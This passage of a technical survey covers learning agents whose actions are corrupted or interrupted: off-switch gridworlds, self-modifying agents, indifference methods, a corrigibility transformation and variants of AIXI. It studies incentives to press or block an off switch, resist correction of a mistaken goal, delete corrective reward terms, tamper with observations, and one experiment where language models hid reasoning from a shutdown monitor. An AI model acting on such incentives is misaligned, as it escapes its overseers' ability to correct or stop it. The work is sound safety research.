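Pressing the button and walking around the whisky both result from the adversarial state incentive, an incentive to steer towards states where corruption does less harm. In the influence diagram for the off-switch grid, the corruption rule affects later rewards by two routes. It influences the policy, which determines whether the agent presses the button, and it directly affects the later actions that the rule can override. These routes meet only after the button has changed the state, so the agent can gain by pressing it.

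A learning rule that removes this incentive to protect the off switch also removes the agent's reason to stay sober. Neither grid tests the adversarial policy incentive, the reason to protect the present action from corruption, which is why Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy behave alike in both. (For the empirical policy value, Langlois and Everitt can draw only part of the diagram, with the later policy held fixed, because this objective is not a single optimisation problem.)

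### Recording damage and interruption differently

Langlois and Everitt propose treating damage as part of the state transitions and interruption as a modification of the action. In the whisky grid, a Q-learning agent would record the moves it intended, so the random moves become part of how the environment responds, and the agent learns that the gold is hard to reach after drinking. In the off-switch grid, the agent would keep recording the executed action, so its values would leave out the interruptions. With these two ways of recording actions, the same algorithm can behave correctly in both grids.

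Telling the two kinds of corruption apart is easy in a simulation, where separate code produces each. When a real robot stops moving, the designer may not know whether a signal or a broken motor stopped it. If motor failures are recorded as interruptions in the training data, the robot learns nothing about avoiding them, and the opposite mistake teaches it to avoid its operator. The method also fails if the supervisor's response depends on what the policy does in other states.

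Some damage also interferes with oversight. Suppose a shortcut through water would ruin only the radio receiver for the robot's off switch. The damage would affect only future interruptions. The robot's values leave those out, which makes it indifferent to interruption but gives it no reason to keep interruption possible, so it has no reason to keep the receiver dry.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

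The whisky changes how well the agent carries out its choices. An agent with access to its own program could also change which choices it makes, or what it is trying to achieve. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by having each action combine an action in the world with a choice of the agent's next policy or utility function. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers. The paper judges the agent's performance by its original utility function, u₁.

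They compare three value functions. Let h' be the history after the action and its result:

- Hedonistic: Q(h,a) = E[ u_next(h') + γV_π(h') ]
- Ignorant: Q(h,a) = E[ u_now(h') + γV_π(h') ]
- Realistic: Q(h,a) = E[ u_now(h') + γV_{π_next}(h') ]

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, so its value function resembles the virtual policy value. A realistic agent predicts the choices of the policy it will actually have.

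Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can replace its utility function with the constant 1. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the agent averages 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it has stopped trying. If the change affects its moves from the next step on, the three value functions give:

| Value function | Keep the goal | Replace it with the constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
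| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, since 1/(1 − γ) = 10 is the highest value possible. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive and collect its new utility. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, then every later policy it adopts performs equally well under u₁, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches.

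Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) already concluded that such an agent will not change its own utility function, but assumed that the agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, so their result covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. They point out that Hibbard's weaker statement holds even for ignorant agents, which have an optimal policy that leaves them unmodified but also others that wreck them.

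The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each action will change it. The theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with its observations, such as by hacking the chess program to report wins. The realistic agent's caution also gives it reason to resist any correction if u₁ is mistaken, because its future self would pursue something else. If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learns, it has reason to stop learning. It may even modify itself to stop exploring, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

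### Compensating the agent

Another approach leaves the agent realistic but adjusts its rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several such methods. Its example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each it serves to someone without. Staff check 1% of attendees at random, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake they find.

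Suppose an attendee looks under age, which in this example means there is a 2/3 probability that they are. If the robot gives them a wristband, its expected penalty is about 0.007 and its expected reward from the drink is about 0.993, so it gives everyone a wristband. The drinks reward was supposed to depend on the wristbands, but it also gives the robot a reason to hand out more of them.

One remedy, the policy counterfactual, bases the reward on whether the person would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. This amounts to whether the person is an adult, which the robot cannot influence. But the real wristband then no longer matters, so nobody can use it to control the robot. Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual restores some control by counting only the drinks served to people staff have checked and relying on what the staff found.

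A designer can make an agent behave as if an event could never happen by giving it the same fixed reward whenever the event occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this works if the agent cannot influence the event's probability. In the off-switch grid, the agent can influence that probability, so the size of the reward matters. If an interrupted episode earns c in total, taking the direct route is worth (42 + c)/2 and pressing the button is worth 38. The agent presses the button if c is below 34, and it gains from being interrupted if c is above 42.

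When the operator changes the agent's goal or policy, a corrective reward automatically gives the agent the expected return it would have had without the change, minus the expected return it now faces. In the off-switch grid this is 42 − (−100) = 142, ignoring discounting. The direct route is then worth 42 with or without an interruption, so the agent takes it. Q-learning on executed actions leads to the same choice without a corrective reward, because its target excludes the interruption.

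The correction has to match the agent's own estimate of its prospects. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* acknowledges that the correction is also unstable, because an agent would not expect to lose anything by deleting the corrective term from its own program. The paper distinguishes indifference from corrigibility, which it describes as actively helping humans guide the agent towards better rewards.

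### Goals that accept updates

Hudson proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible, which here means that the agent has no incentive to avoid updates to its goal, including shutdown, that arrive through designated channels. Formally, a goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive these updates never changes which actions are optimal for the agent. It is also interruptible if the possibility of an update cutting an action short never changes which actions are optimal.

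The construction begins by letting the agent refuse updates at no cost, so that it has no reason to pay for a detour to the button. Each action then has a base part, such as a move, and a decision to refuse or accept. The new goal rewards every base action with the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent looks only at this immediate reward and does not plan for later ones (its discount factor is zero), because the reward already contains the long-term value. With the returns from the off-switch grid, again without discounting, this gives:

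| Choice | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | −29 | 42 + δ |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 38 | 38 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 38 | 38 + δ |

The best choice is now to go straight and accept shutdown. Simpler fixes fail in this example. An agent that is not allowed to refuse shutdown goes to the button, and an agent that is rewarded for each shutdown goes back to trigger a shutdown.

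Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original goal places no value on its own preservation. An optimal agent with the new goal can take the same base actions as before while accepting every update, and it performs as well on the original goal until the first update request. This comparison assumes that an action's effect on the environment does not depend on the agent's goal. Hudson also shows that the new goal gives the agent reason to allow overrides in the middle of an action and to avoid deliberately modifying itself.

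The construction also distinguishes interruption from damage. The values used to define the new reward leave out updates through designated channels but include everything else that may happen to the agent, such as a broken motor. So the agent should protect its motors but accept a shutdown. As with Langlois and Everitt's remedy, the designer has to make this distinction, here by designating the channels.

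Hudson compares this with a 2025 proposal by Thornley, under which an agent compares only histories of equal length and so does not give anything up to prolong its own operation. Hudson objects that Thornley's proposal can lower performance and makes the agent treat even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. In Hudson's gridworld experiments, standard training produced agents that avoided updates, and the transformation corrected this. In an experiment with language models, instructions based on the transformation greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

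The new goal depends on predictions of what would happen if the agent refused an update. An agent that always accepts gets no new data about refusals, so errors in these predictions may persist. The proof also doesn't rule out blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by doing so. If the button lay on the direct route, pressing it and leaving it alone would be equally good under the new goal. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure the agent always loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

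## Agents that learn from their whole history

An agent needs a record of its actions to credit rewards to them. An agent that learns from its whole history also uses this record to infer what kind of environment it is in, so whether the record lists intended or executed actions can affect all its later beliefs.

### AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step t, it chooses an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, made up of an observation and a reward. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept, which may depend on the entire history h of earlier actions and percepts. The environment doesn't need a state that summarises the past, so ν can describe a motor that wears out or a supervisor who holds past mistakes against the agent.

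AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, or at least approximate from below. Before any experience, it gives ν the weight 2^{−K(ν)}, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, it gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI predicts the next percept with the weighted average

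ξ(e_t|h,a_t) = Σ_ν w(ν|h) ν(e_t|h,a_t)

and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(ν|h a_t e_t) = w(ν|h) ν(e_t|h,a_t) / ξ(e_t|h,a_t)

AIXI follows the policy that would earn the highest expected discounted reward if ξ were the true environment. No computer could run it, but Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, call it the gold standard for decisions in unknown environments.

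AIXI's update takes the action as given and compares how well each environment predicted the percept that followed. AIXI therefore learns nothing from the mere fact that it took an action it would not have expected to take.

### After an action AIXI would not have chosen

Maximising value from the first step determines what AIXI does only after histories that its own policy can produce. Suppose AIXI would always open the left of two doors. Policies that differ only in what they do after the right door is opened are then equally good, because none of them produces that history. Corruption can lead to such histories by causing the right door to be opened instead.

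Under the usual extension, AIXI maximises its expected reward from whatever history it finds itself in. If it intended Forward but the history records Jump, it continues as if someone else had briefly taken control and chosen Jump. It learns what follows a Jump, but not how often an intended Forward becomes one, and it plans as though the environment will execute all its later choices. This agent is the history-based counterpart of Q-learning on executed actions.

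In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them.

AIXI can still learn about many other effects of its hardware. In the Heating Up game, which Nate Soares proposed as a problem for AIXI, an agent can take one prize from a box or run a long computation that would unlock all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn the connection between those computations and the prizes like any other. The agent has a problem only if the heat makes its hardware carry out actions the agent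 did not choose.

The best-known version of this difficulty is the anvil problem. In all of AIXI's hypotheses, the environment affects the agent only through percepts, as a video game affects its player only through the screen. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its choices come from a computer inside the environment, or in which crushing that computer would change them. Critics have therefore suggested that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

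People can learn from a drug or a head injury that physical events alter their behaviour. Under the usual extension, AIXI can't learn this from similar experience, because it treats the altered actions as somebody else's choices. This difference weakens the reply that people have long believed in an immaterial soul and still mostly avoided anvils.

### Recomputing what the agent intended

Wyeth and Hutter devised a different extension, which Wyeth later named hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. Hardened AIXI discards the record of executed actions and keeps the percepts. It first works out what AIXI would have chosen at step 1. It combines that action with the first percept to work out the choice at step 2, and so on up to the present:

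a*_t = π(a*₁e₁ … a*_{t−1}e_{t−1})

Here π is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties so that the same history always gives the same action. After t steps, the recomputation takes about t times as long as a single choice.

The corruption rule can now depend on the history. Let f(b_t | b_{<t}, a_t, e_{<t}) be the probability that the environment receives b_t when the agent intends a_t, given the earlier executed actions b_{<t} and percepts e_{<t}. For any policy π, the corrupted policy f∘π is

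(f∘π)(b_t|h) = Σ_a f(b_t | b_{<t}, a, e_{<t}) π(a|h)

where h contains the executed actions and the percepts. The corruption can also go into the environment. If μ is the true environment, let μ_f be the one that takes in intended actions, corrupts them and responds as μ would:

μ_f(e_{1:t} || a_{1:t}) = Σ_{b_{1:t}} Π_i f(b_i | b_{<i}, a_i, e_{<i}) μ(e_i | b_{1:i}, e_{<i})

The double bar separates the percepts from the actions they respond to. If μ is an MDP and f depends only on the current state and intention, then μ_f is the altered MDP.

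Write π_off for hardened AIXI. The theorem states that f∘π_off earns the same expected return in μ as AIXI earns in μ_f. To prove it, fix any sequence of percepts e_{1:t}. Hardened AIXI's intention at step i is a*_i, which depends only on the earlier percepts. The probability that the environment executes b_{1:t} and produces e_{1:t} is therefore

Π_i f(b_i | b_{<i}, a*_i, e_{<i}) μ(e_i | b_{1:i}, e_{<i})

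Summing over all possible executed actions gives μ_f(e_{1:t} || a*_{1:t}). When AIXI acts in μ_f, its history contains its own choices, so after the same percepts it also chooses a*₁, a*₂ and so on. The percepts therefore have the same probability. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the expected returns are equal.

The proof still works if f also depends on earlier intentions, because these too follow from the percepts. This covers the motor that either always or never responds to a command, which a rule based only on the current state and intention could not describe.

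### Equal to AIXI, which may not be good

The proof doesn't rely on AIXI maximising anything, so the same construction works for every deterministic policy, including one that always intends Jump. The theorem shows that hardened AIXI handles corruption as well as AIXI would if the corruption were an ordinary part of its environment, but not how well AIXI would do in that environment.

AIXI is optimal only relative to its beliefs. If μ and f are computable, then μ_f is among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI's predictions for the actions it takes converge to the truth. But it may never test its beliefs about other actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with "dogmatic" beliefs. Such an agent might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never tries anything else and never discovers the mistake.

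The function f alters only the agent's outputs. The theorem assumes that the memory of past percepts is intact and that the recomputation is correct. Radiation that erased the robot's memory would violate this assumption.

When a rule depends on the whole policy, such as one applied by a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation, the equality still holds for each policy separately. But μ_f changes with the policy, so AIXI again has no single environment in which to compare its options.

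### Ten crossings of the bridge

Suppose an agent crosses the bridge ten times and intends Forward each time, but the outside process turns three of the Forwards into Jumps. The agent receives a reward of 10 seven times and a reward of −10 three times.

| | Usual extension | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the record | 7 Forward, 3 Jump | 10 Forward |
| Rewards credited to Forward | Seven of 10 | Seven of 10, three of −10 |
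| Average for Forward | 10 | 4 |
| Best action if Careful is worth 7 | Forward | Careful |

AIXI weights hypotheses rather than keeping averages, but its weights move in the same direction. Suppose that under one hypothesis Forward always earns 10, and under a second it earns 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. With the executed record, the first hypothesis gives the results of all seven Forwards probability 1 and the second gives them 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, so the evidence favours the first by about 12 to 1. With the recomputed record, a single reward of −10 after an intended Forward rules out the first hypothesis.

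An agent that keeps the executed record will therefore go on planning to execute Forward, however long the corruption continues.

Hardened AIXI loses nothing by discarding the separate record of executed actions if its percepts always reveal them. An agent cannot tell from its intended actions and rewards alone whether an outside process is changing its actions or the planks are giving way. But if it has a camera, it can see what it did. When it receives a reward of −10, it sees itself either jumping or walking onto a plank that breaks, so the two explanations predict different percepts.

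### Does hardened AIXI avoid the anvil?

Suppose that engineers briefly disturb the box containing the agent's computer without damaging it. Through its camera, the agent sees its arm make movements it did not intend, but only while the engineers are disturbing the box. The agent can explain this with the short hypothesis that certain physical changes to the box alter the arm's movements. The same hypothesis predicts that dropping an anvil on the box would alter them permanently, perhaps leaving the agent with no reward ever again. The agent then has a strong reason to keep anvils away from the box, even though none of its hypotheses describes its choices as being computed inside it.

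The box also produces the agent's movements when nobody is disturbing it, so the agent might conclude that physics determines every movement and that its choices have no effect. But predicting the box's output from physics is extremely hard, whereas the recomputed intention matches the movement exactly whenever nothing interferes. Hypotheses in which the agent's choices matter therefore predict better and gain weight. This argument is informal, and it assumes a very good approximation of AIXI and engineers who provide harmless lessons before the agent can do itself serious damage.

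A real machine could only approximate AIXI by estimating what AIXI would have done. With more computing power, the machine's estimates would improve, and it might disagree with some of its earlier choices, which would then look to it like corrupted actions. It might conclude that computing power protects against corruption and try to get more, though nobody has proved that this would happen.

### Self-AIXI

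Hardened AIXI relies on planning all its future intentions. Another family of agents predicts its own later actions from its past ones. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced, keeps AIXI's mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies:

ζ(a|h) = Σ_π ω(π|h) π(a|h)

The weight ω(π|h) rises when policy π predicts the agent's actions well. Self-AIXI then optimises only its present action, taking the one with the highest value Q(h,a), calculated on the assumption that percepts come from ξ and all later actions from ζ.

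Looking one step ahead can still lead to far-sighted behaviour. The agent first makes a one-step improvement on the choices ζ predicts. As ζ learns to predict these improved choices, another one-step improvement amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. The method resembles MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the results of its own search. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

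Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to model learning without long searches, not to remedy corruption. But if its record contains executed actions, ζ learns the executed policy. The clean-up robot would then predict that it misbehaves in certain rooms, so the value of entering them would fall.

### Joint AIXI and learning from one's own actions

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about policies only from actions and its beliefs about environments only from percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines joint AIXI, which instead uses one universal mixture over whole sequences of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis in the mixture predicts both what the agent does and what it observes, so a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the agent's action a high probability.

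Learning from its own actions can help an agent detect corruption. Suppose the clean-up robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the room it is in has high radiation. The robot moves erratically half the time in such a room and 1% of the time elsewhere. After one erratic movement, the probability of high radiation is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. AIXI and Self-AIXI would not change their estimate until they received a percept that was evidence about the radiation.

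The same reasoning can mislead an agent when it chooses an action. When it evaluates a useful but unusual movement, it conditions on making that movement and again concludes that radiation is likely, so it undervalues the movement. Evidential decision theory evaluates actions this way, treating a choice as evidence about the world as well as a cause of later events.

Joint AIXI also has a problem with learning. Its hypotheses can be approximated computably from below, but its own choices are harder to compute. No hypothesis therefore describes the whole sequence that it produces, and the usual proof of convergence does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter prove that prediction can fail even in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the mixture never settles on the correct prediction, and the total probability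 that it gives to the correct rewards falls to zero as the sequence grows. AIXI's own mixture, which takes the actions as given, does not have this problem.

The agent can avoid this particular failure by rescaling the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol at every step so that they add up to one. They can otherwise add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. An agent that rescales them eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

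The failure occurs only with a specially constructed sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence, so it may still learn well in practice.

### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

A reflective oracle is a more thorough solution. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program can consult the same oracle. Such a program could try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then doing the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering with a fair coin toss. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, in which case either answer is acceptable. Earlier researchers proved that consistent oracles of this kind exist.

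If all hypotheses may consult the oracle, a program that also consults it can carry out the agent's reasoning. The agent's own behaviour is then among its hypotheses, and its predictions converge along the history that it actually produces. Wyeth combines such a mixture with Self-AIXI's one-step choice and calls the result self-reflective AIXI. With ξ now standing for the joint mixture, it chooses the action that maximises

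Q_ξ(h,a) = E_ξ[ r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … | h,a ]

The expectation covers the agent's own later actions as well as the percepts.

With a reflective oracle, the choice between a joint and a separate mixture matters less than one might expect. Wyeth shows that each kind of mixture assigns a fixed positive share of its weight to the other. An agent that starts with separate beliefs about its actions and its environment can therefore learn that the two are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they are not.

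### Self-reflective AIXI under corruption

Let ν be the environment, π the agent's policy and f the corruption rule, all computable with the help of the oracle. Suppose also that every action always has at least some fixed chance c of being the one executed. Wyeth states that the agent's values then converge to those of the corrupted policy:

Q_ξ(h,a) → Q_ν^{f∘π}(h,a)

The minimum chance c matters because the agent's predictions become accurate only for what actually happens. If the probability it gives to any event involving the next action and everything after it is wrong by at most d, then its predictions conditional on an action of probability c are wrong by at most 2d/c. This bound goes to zero along with d if c is fixed, but if an action never occurs, the agent's estimate of its value can stay wrong forever.

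In the limit, self-reflective AIXI selects an action whose Q is within any chosen ε of the highest. This Q is the empirical policy value, so picking the action with the highest Q is right only if the agent's current choice takes effect, or if corruption doesn't change the ranking of actions.

Wyeth describes two kinds of situation in which the agent can safely use the ranking to choose what to intend. In "out-of-control" situations, f does not depend on the agent's intention, so all intentions are equally good. In "noisy" situations, each other action replaces the intended one with the same small probability δ. With n actions and δ below 1/n, this is the earlier model of random replacement with ρ = nδ, so the best action to execute is also the best to intend.

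This makes precise Wyeth's remark that the corrupted policy satisfies the Bellman equations when the agent is "in control". The value of a history contains the maximum over the agent's actions where its choice has an effect, and is otherwise an average over whatever f does.

Swapped actions do not fit these conditions. If f always exchanges two actions, self-reflective AIXI selects the one it wants and gets the other, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to select the unwanted action to get the one it wants. Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's response fairly reasonable, arguing that a decision theory should tell an agent which action it wants when it has control. Once the agents have accurate beliefs about the bridge, AIXI with the usual extension earns the same there as an agent using the Bellman optimality objective, self-reflective AIXI the same as one using the empirical policy value,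 and hardened AIXI the same as one maximising reward.

Accurate self-prediction does not prevent the other failure of the empirical policy value either. In the problem with Wait, Leave and Jump, an agent that correctly predicts it will always intend Leave keeps intending Leave, although waiting would earn more.

### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its own actions can go wrong even when nothing corrupts those actions. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island but would rather stay where it is than drown. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Its best plan is to jump in and swim.

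Suppose staying ashore is worth 0.5, being on the other island is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0. Jumping takes one step and earns nothing in that step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal plan of jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9. An agent that plans its future actions therefore jumps. An agent that predicts them, and thinks it would swim with probability p, values jumping at 0.9p, so it stays ashore if p is below about 0.56. It then never observes what it would do in the water, so p may never change.

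The proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI needs an assumption to exclude such cases. Let Δ(h) be the difference between the optimal value after h and the value that the agent predicts for itself. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on,

E[ max_a Σ_e ξ(e|h,a) Δ(hae) ] ≤ (1 + α) E[ Δ(hae) ]

for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ. On the right, the next action comes from the agent's policy. The assumption says that the expected shortfall after the worst next action is not much larger than after the agent's own.

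The proof uses the assumption as follows. If the agent's best available action beats its predicted behaviour by at most β on average, then the average shortfall now is at most β plus γ times the average shortfall after the worst next action. By the assumption, this is at most β plus γ(1 + α) times the average shortfall one step later. Repeating the argument bounds the shortfall by β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). As ζ learns to predict the agent, β goes to zero, and so does the shortfall.

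An agent that stays ashore and expects to go on doing so has a shortfall of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 if it stays one more step, and 1 − p if it jumps. With γ = 0.9, the assumption requires 1 − p to be less than 0.4/0.9, so p must be above 0.56. But an agent with such a p would jump, so the assumption fails for every agent that stays ashore in this example. Wyeth objects that the condition essentially assumes the conclusion. Catt and colleagues conjectured that it holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments.

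### The self-trust theorem and its gap

Wyeth tried to replace this condition with a more transparent one. Let ψ be a deterministic environment and π_S the policy of self-reflective AIXI. Suppose the agent gives probability at least 1 − κ to the hypothesis that the environment is ψ and that its own actions come from π_S. In the self-trust theorem, Wyeth claims that, for any ε > 0, π_S is within ε of optimal in ψ if κ is small enough.

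The agent would only have to expect that it will keep choosing in the same way, without assuming that it is optimal. Evidence of corruption could still overturn this trust. In the exact case, where the agent is certain of ψ and assigns itself the correct policy after every history, the claim is the familiar result that a policy greedy with respect to its own values is optimal.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as "currently broken". The proof replaces the value of π_S with a series of maxima over actions. This step is valid only if the agent does not undervalue the actions it rejects. But the agent can underestimate the values of actions outside its policy, so π_S may reject an action that is better than the one it takes.

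The islands show how this can happen despite almost complete self-trust. Give the agent a mixture with three hypotheses, all of which have the correct environment:

| Hypothesis about the agent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Always stays ashore | 0.99 |
| Jumps and sinks | 0.0099 |
| Jumps and swims | 0.0001 |

The agent expects 0.5 from staying. To evaluate jumping, it must condition on an action that the first hypothesis rules out, so only the other two hypotheses remain. Under those, the probability of swimming is 0.0001/0.01 = 1%, so jumping is worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The agent therefore stays ashore, as it was 99% sure it would, and loses 0.4 compared with the optimal plan. Dividing the two small weights by a million would not change this result, because only their ratio matters. But if the agent fell in, it would swim, because it would then compare swimming and sinking directly and find swimming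 better.

A hand-built mixture does not refute a theorem about universal mixtures, whose weights come from program lengths. Wyeth still doubts that the theorem is true as stated. It might hold with a special "cooperative" oracle, but the warning was still in place in May 2026.

### Planning more steps ahead

Meulemans and colleagues settle a question closely related to the self-trust theorem, but they do not repair the theorem itself. Their agents use a joint mixture over "universes", each containing the agent and its environment. Such an agent plans its next k actions and relies on self-prediction after that. With k = 1, it chooses as self-reflective AIXI does.

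Program lengths depend on the programming language, or formally on a reference machine. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for every fixed k, there is a reference machine and a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the best policy given its own beliefs, even though the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe. The result also covers Self-AIXI, so it disproves the conjecture of Catt and colleagues. Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth pointed out this failure at about the same time but did not prove it rigorously.

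They also prove that if the number of planned steps grows without limit and the agent's calculation errors shrink to zero, its behaviour comes arbitrarily close to the best policy given its beliefs. This result does not require the sensible off-policy condition. The agent's beliefs may still be wrong about actions it never tries.

In these theorems, the environment receives the actions that the agent chooses. Under corruption, a longer planning horizon can do harm, because the agent assumes it will control every action it plans. Planning two steps is enough for the agent to reach the other island. On the bridge, planning two steps brings back the plan of Short and Forward. In the next table, the agent again has accurate beliefs about the environment but is unsure whether it would swim (p = 0.5). On the bridge, Forward becomes Jump with probability 0.3.

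| Agent | Islands | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Plans one step, then predicts itself | Stays, 0.5 | Long, 6 |
| Plans two steps, then predicts itself | Jumps and swims, 0.9 | Short and Forward, 3.6 |
| Hardened AIXI | Jumps and swims, 0.9 | Short and Careful, 6.3 |

Hardened AIXI does well on both because it plans all its intentions and uses its model of the environment to predict the corruption. This works as long as its later intentions are as good as it expects. If cold water impaired the agent's judgement so that it chose to sink, hardened AIXI would still jump in, while an agent that predicted this choice would stay ashore.

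## Should a plan allow for one's own future errors?

The virtual policy value assumes that the agent will carry out its later plans, while the empirical policy value allows for the possibility that it won't. Game theorists and moral philosophers have argued about a similar choice since the 1970s, for different reasons.

### The trembling hand

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. Some equilibria include bad choices at points that play never reaches, where those choices don't affect payoffs. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, dealt with these by assuming that players may "tremble", so that every action has a small chance of being taken by mistake. A perfect equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with trembles as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero.

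In the notation of Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, a player who intends action c with probability b(c) plays it with probability

b_η(c) = (1 − η_h) b(c) + η(c)

where η(c) is the chance of playing c by mistake and η_h is the sum of these chances over all the actions at decision point h. This is the earlier model of random replacement with ρ = η_h.

If a player moves more than once, the theory must also specify whose trembles she expects. Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium, for games written as trees of successive moves, treats each of her decision points as if a separate agent controlled it. Each agent allows for trembles by all the others, so the player allows for her own later mistakes. In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, introduced in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984), she allows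 only for other players' mistakes. An MDP is a one-player game, so a quasi-perfect plan for it ignores trembles altogether.

### Mertens's vote

*Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) describes a game in which two players hold a secret vote on which of them should do an effortless task. Both receive 1 if whoever does the task gets it right, and 0 otherwise. If both vote for the same player, she does it. If each votes for herself, a coin toss picks one of them, who doesn't learn how she was chosen. If each votes for the other, a third person, who never makes mistakes, does it.

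Suppose player 1 can rely on herself to do the task correctly. If player 2 votes for player 1, player 1 gets a payoff of 1 whichever way she votes. If player 2 votes for herself, player 1 does better to vote for herself too, because player 2, who might get the task wrong, then does it only half the time. Voting for player 2 is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. The same holds for player 2, so in the quasi-perfect equilibrium each player votes for herself.

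Suppose each player also allows for her own mistakes, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 fail at the task. If both vote for themselves, the task succeeds with probability 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂)/2. If ε₁ is larger, player 1 can raise this to 1 − ε₂ by voting for player 2. Player 2 then gains by voting for player 1, because that gives the task to the third person, unless the risk that player 1 votes for herself by mistake outweighs this gain. If ε₁ = ε₂, the small chance of a mistaken vote is enough to make each player prefer voting for the other. Under extensive-form perfection, at least one player therefore always casts a dominated vote, however small the trembles. Mertens argued that quasi-perfection may be the better concept.

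If the errors are real, there is a good reply to the dominance argument, which relies on a strategy that neither player has, doing the task correctly for certain. Suppose the players get the task wrong 2% and 1% of the time. Ignoring mistakes in the voting itself, their success rate is 98.5% if they vote for themselves and 100% if they vote for each other. An agent on the bridge makes the same error if it ignores corruption, because it compares executed actions when it can only choose intended ones.

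Blume and Meier make a similar reply with a one-player game. The player can take a payoff of 1 at once, or move on and then choose between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection permits her to move on, since she is sure she will choose the 1. But if she might choose wrongly with probability ε, moving on is worth only 1 − ε, and Blume and Meier see no reason for her to take the risk.

Blume and Meier's own concept keeps a player's errors in the calculation but makes them infinitely less likely than everyone else's. They first let her own trembles shrink to zero while the others' stay fixed, and then let the others' shrink. She now takes the 1 immediately, and the two voters vote for themselves. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists and never uses a dominated strategy, whether one treats each player as a single agent or as several. However, each voter must believe that she is far more reliable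 than the other, and these two beliefs can't both be true.

In game theory, this disagreement mostly concerns ties, because a vanishingly small tremble can affect the choice only between options that are otherwise equally good. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that the two concepts coincide in generic games, which roughly means for almost all payoffs. Whether to allow for one's own future errors matters much more for an agent whose actions fail 30% of the time.

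### Professor Procrastinate

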